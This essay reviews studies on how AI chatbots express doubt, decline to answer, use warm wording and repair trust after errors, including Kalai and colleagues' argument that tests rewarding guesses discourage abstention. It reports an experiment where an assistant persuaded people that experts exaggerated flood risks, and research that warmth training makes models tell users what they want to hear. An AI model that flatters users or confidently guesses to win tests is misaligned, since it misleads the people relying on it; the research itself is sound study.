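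Kim and colleagues conclude that doubt expressed in the first person has a stronger effect than doubt expressed impersonally. The evidence for this is weak, because neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly between the two wordings. In the impersonal group, agreement was 84.7% on answers without a doubtful phrase and 70.9% on answers with one. The drop in the first-person group was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%. First-person doubt did clearly reduce how much people wanted to use the system, compared with both of the other AI groups.

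The researchers attached the phrases at random, so an answer that expressed doubt was no more likely to be wrong than any other. A first-person phrase lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, first-person phrases improve accuracy overall only if more than about 26% of the answers they are attached to are wrong. For impersonal phrases, the threshold is about 43%.

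These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. But they suggest that if a chatbot errs 5% of the time, expressing doubt at random would make its users less accurate. To avoid this, the answers it expresses doubt about would have to be wrong at least five times as often as its answers overall.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Confident or doubtful wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The rate was also 68% after "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. Doubtful wording had much less effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, perhaps because the phrase there introduced a full answer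 with links.

A phrase such as "fairly sure" has no fixed meaning, so researchers have to establish how people understand it before they can compare it with a model's accuracy. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), an AI model wrote answers at five levels of confidence, the lowest being a refusal to answer, and people then annotated the sentences.

Models' wording has often been a poor guide to their accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Mielke and others in which models' expressions of confidence and doubt were poorly calibrated. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

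The cause isn't always a lack of information inside the model. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which show that after the first stage of training, the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, but that the match was worse after later training. Both models are now old, and newer ones may express their confidence more accurately.

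### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call *abstention*. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

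A model has little choice but to guess or decline when asked for some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which it can't work out from other people's birthdays. According to a mathematical analysis by Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but developers have less reason to do this if they judge models by tests that reward guessing.

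Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can then expect to score

q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 95%, a wrong answer loses 19 points, so a model that is 90% sure does better to decline.

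#### What a refusal gains and loses

Suppose a user asks a model 1,000 questions. The model is right 99% of the time on 800 of them, 90% of the time on another 100 and 60% of the time on the hardest 100, and it can tell the three groups apart. Each answer saves the user 20 minutes, and she doesn't check any of them. When the model declines to answer, she does the task by hand, which saves no time. The last two columns show the total time she saves if each error wastes 400 minutes, as in the earlier examples, and if it wastes only 30.

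| Questions the model declines | Right | Wrong | Minutes saved (error loses 400) | Minutes saved (error loses 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 942 | 58 | −3,200 | 18,260 |
| The hardest 100 | 882 | 18 | 10,800 | 17,460 |
| The hardest 200 | 792 | 8 | 12,800 | 15,760 |

A model that declines the hardest 100 questions avoids 40 errors and loses 60 useful answers. Declining the next 100 as well avoids only 10 more errors and loses 90 more useful answers. Declining all 200 is still worthwhile for a user whose errors are serious, but a user whose errors are minor does best with a model that answers everything. That model also scores highest on a test that counts only right answers, even though it is the worst of the three for a user whose errors are serious.

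A doubtful answer can be better than a refusal if the user is willing to check it. On the earlier figures for check time and errors caught, an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong gains her 4 minutes if she checks it. She would do best with a model that answers plainly when its chance of error is below 2.5%, adds a warning between 2.5% and 15%, and declines to answer above 15%.

The argument about grading is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it only with theory and a survey of tests. They did not train the same model under both grading rules and compare how many errors it made. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which repeats the argument in a summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*. A company that trains its own models can reward abstention whether or not public tests do. Test writers can state how confident a model should be before it answers,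 but a chatbot seldom has information about how much harm an error would do to the person asking.

### Warm wording

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues tested whether a friendly tone makes people less careful. They gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that provided the same information but opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy or on whether they visited other websites. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.03).

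People agreed more with wrong answers without becoming less accurate, which was possible because each question had four options and a participant could switch from another wrong answer to the chatbot's. The estimated effect of warmth on agreement was about as large when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057), and across all answers it was not significant (p = 0.077). Warmth may therefore have made people slightly more inclined to agree in general. With this many comparisons, the one significant result could also be due to chance.

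In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested the effect of warmth when an AI contradicts experts. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning flood barriers, for which experts recommended a budget to cover risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and then questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and for some people it drew comparisons with their work, studies or hobbies.

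Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% in each group rejected it after talking to the assistant. Neither warmth nor the personal comparisons had a detectable effect on this decision or on trust. The neutral assistant without comparisons lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or comparisons alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while adding both made little difference. The effects of adding only one were no longer significant after adjusting for the length and readability of the answers.

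The many changes of mind don't show that people prefer an AI's judgement to that of experts. Participants read the experts' view first, then talked to an assistant that could answer questions and invited them to reconsider. No group heard the same arguments from a person. There was also no right decision, so following the assistant wasn't necessarily overreliance. But trust and reliance diverged here too. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to follow it.

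A study described by The Decoder also found that whether an AI's advice sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how people judged their own fault in a conflict. Warmth may do more harm by changing what the model answers. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research by Ibrahim and others showing that training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate and more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

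### Apologies, denials, promises and updates

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested what a system can do after making errors. They had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had correctly identified pictures of shapes or animals. Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a circle or a cat, and the rest showed obscure animals or invented shapes. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten.

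Trust in the AI fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale while it was making errors. Before the last ten trials, some participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced a technical update, while others saw no message. After those trials, people who had seen the update message trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had seen no message, although it had been equally accurate for both groups. The people who saw the update message also trusted it more than they had before the errors.

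The promise worked no better than silence. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but its advantage over silence was only about 0.3 points, and Pareek and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. With only 30 people per message in each task, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The comparison also used trust ratings, so it doesn't show which message led people to accept more of the AI's answers.

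Nobody had updated the AI, but it did become more accurate after the message, so much of the regained trust was justified. The same message can make calibration worse if the tool hasn't improved. The user in the earlier example checks a tool that she knows errs 5% of the time. If the developer announces an update that changes nothing, and she comes to believe the error rate is 2%, she will stop checking, and uncaught errors will rise from 1% of outputs to 5%. The announcement would have improved her calibration if the update had cut the error rate to 2%.

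An apology doesn't tell the user how likely the next answer is to be wrong. A correction is more useful because it replaces a particular wrong answer. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected itself was the only one that fixed an error without losing credibility, though some participants still trusted it less than before the error. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people building LEGO cars with an AI assistant trusted it more if it told them about its mistakes.

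A tool's messages about its errors lose their effect if the errors continue. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust in a robot after three mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than after simpler responses. This reaction is reasonable, since repeated errors are better evidence about a tool than its apologies are.

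#### Messages and continued use

Restoring trust is also different from keeping users. TU Dortmund, a German university, reports an experiment in which 261 people used an AI agent that failed. Explanations of the AI's output and human-like responses such as apologies restored trust about equally well, but significantly more people kept using the agent after explanations. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people generally preferred apologies that explained the error, though this varied with the type of error and the person.

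*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT and found that apologies were the strongest positive predictor of sustained engagement. Errors and statements about what ChatGPT could not do were negative predictors. But the apologies may not have caused the engagement. ChatGPT often apologises after a user objects, so an apology may only indicate that the student was persistent enough to argue.

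### The commercial cost of showing doubt

A company may lose customers if its model expresses doubt, even when the doubt helps those customers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt made people want to use the search engine less. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which blunt refusals made users less satisfied and poor handling of errors led some to abandon the conversation. Some refusals follow safety or legal rules, though, and users may resent those more than an honest "I don't know".

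Refusals are also easier to notice than errors. Suppose the user in the 1,000-question example notices a quarter of the wrong answers. If the model answers everything, it makes 58 errors and she notices about 15. If it declines the hardest 100 questions, it makes 18 errors and she notices about five, but she also sees 100 refusals. By her count, the more careful model has failed about seven times as often. She may switch to a competitor whose model guesses, even though it makes three times as many errors.

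Other evidence suggests that expressing doubt doesn't always drive people away. Doubt worded impersonally did not reduce people's desire to use the search engine, and neither wording significantly changed how trustworthy they thought it was. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Radensky and others on music recommendations, in which accurate statements of confidence raised trust the most. Their own system expressed doubt in half of its answers, whether or not those answers were right. A model that expressed doubt less often and more accurately would probably annoy people less.

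These experiments measured what people thought of a system after a short session, and did not follow paying customers to see who left. Over a longer period, customers might value a model that signals uncertainty, but only if they find out when confident answers are wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people became less willing to follow a bad adviser only when they learned the correct answers. If customers rarely get such feedback, a company may gain little business by avoiding errors its customers would never have noticed.
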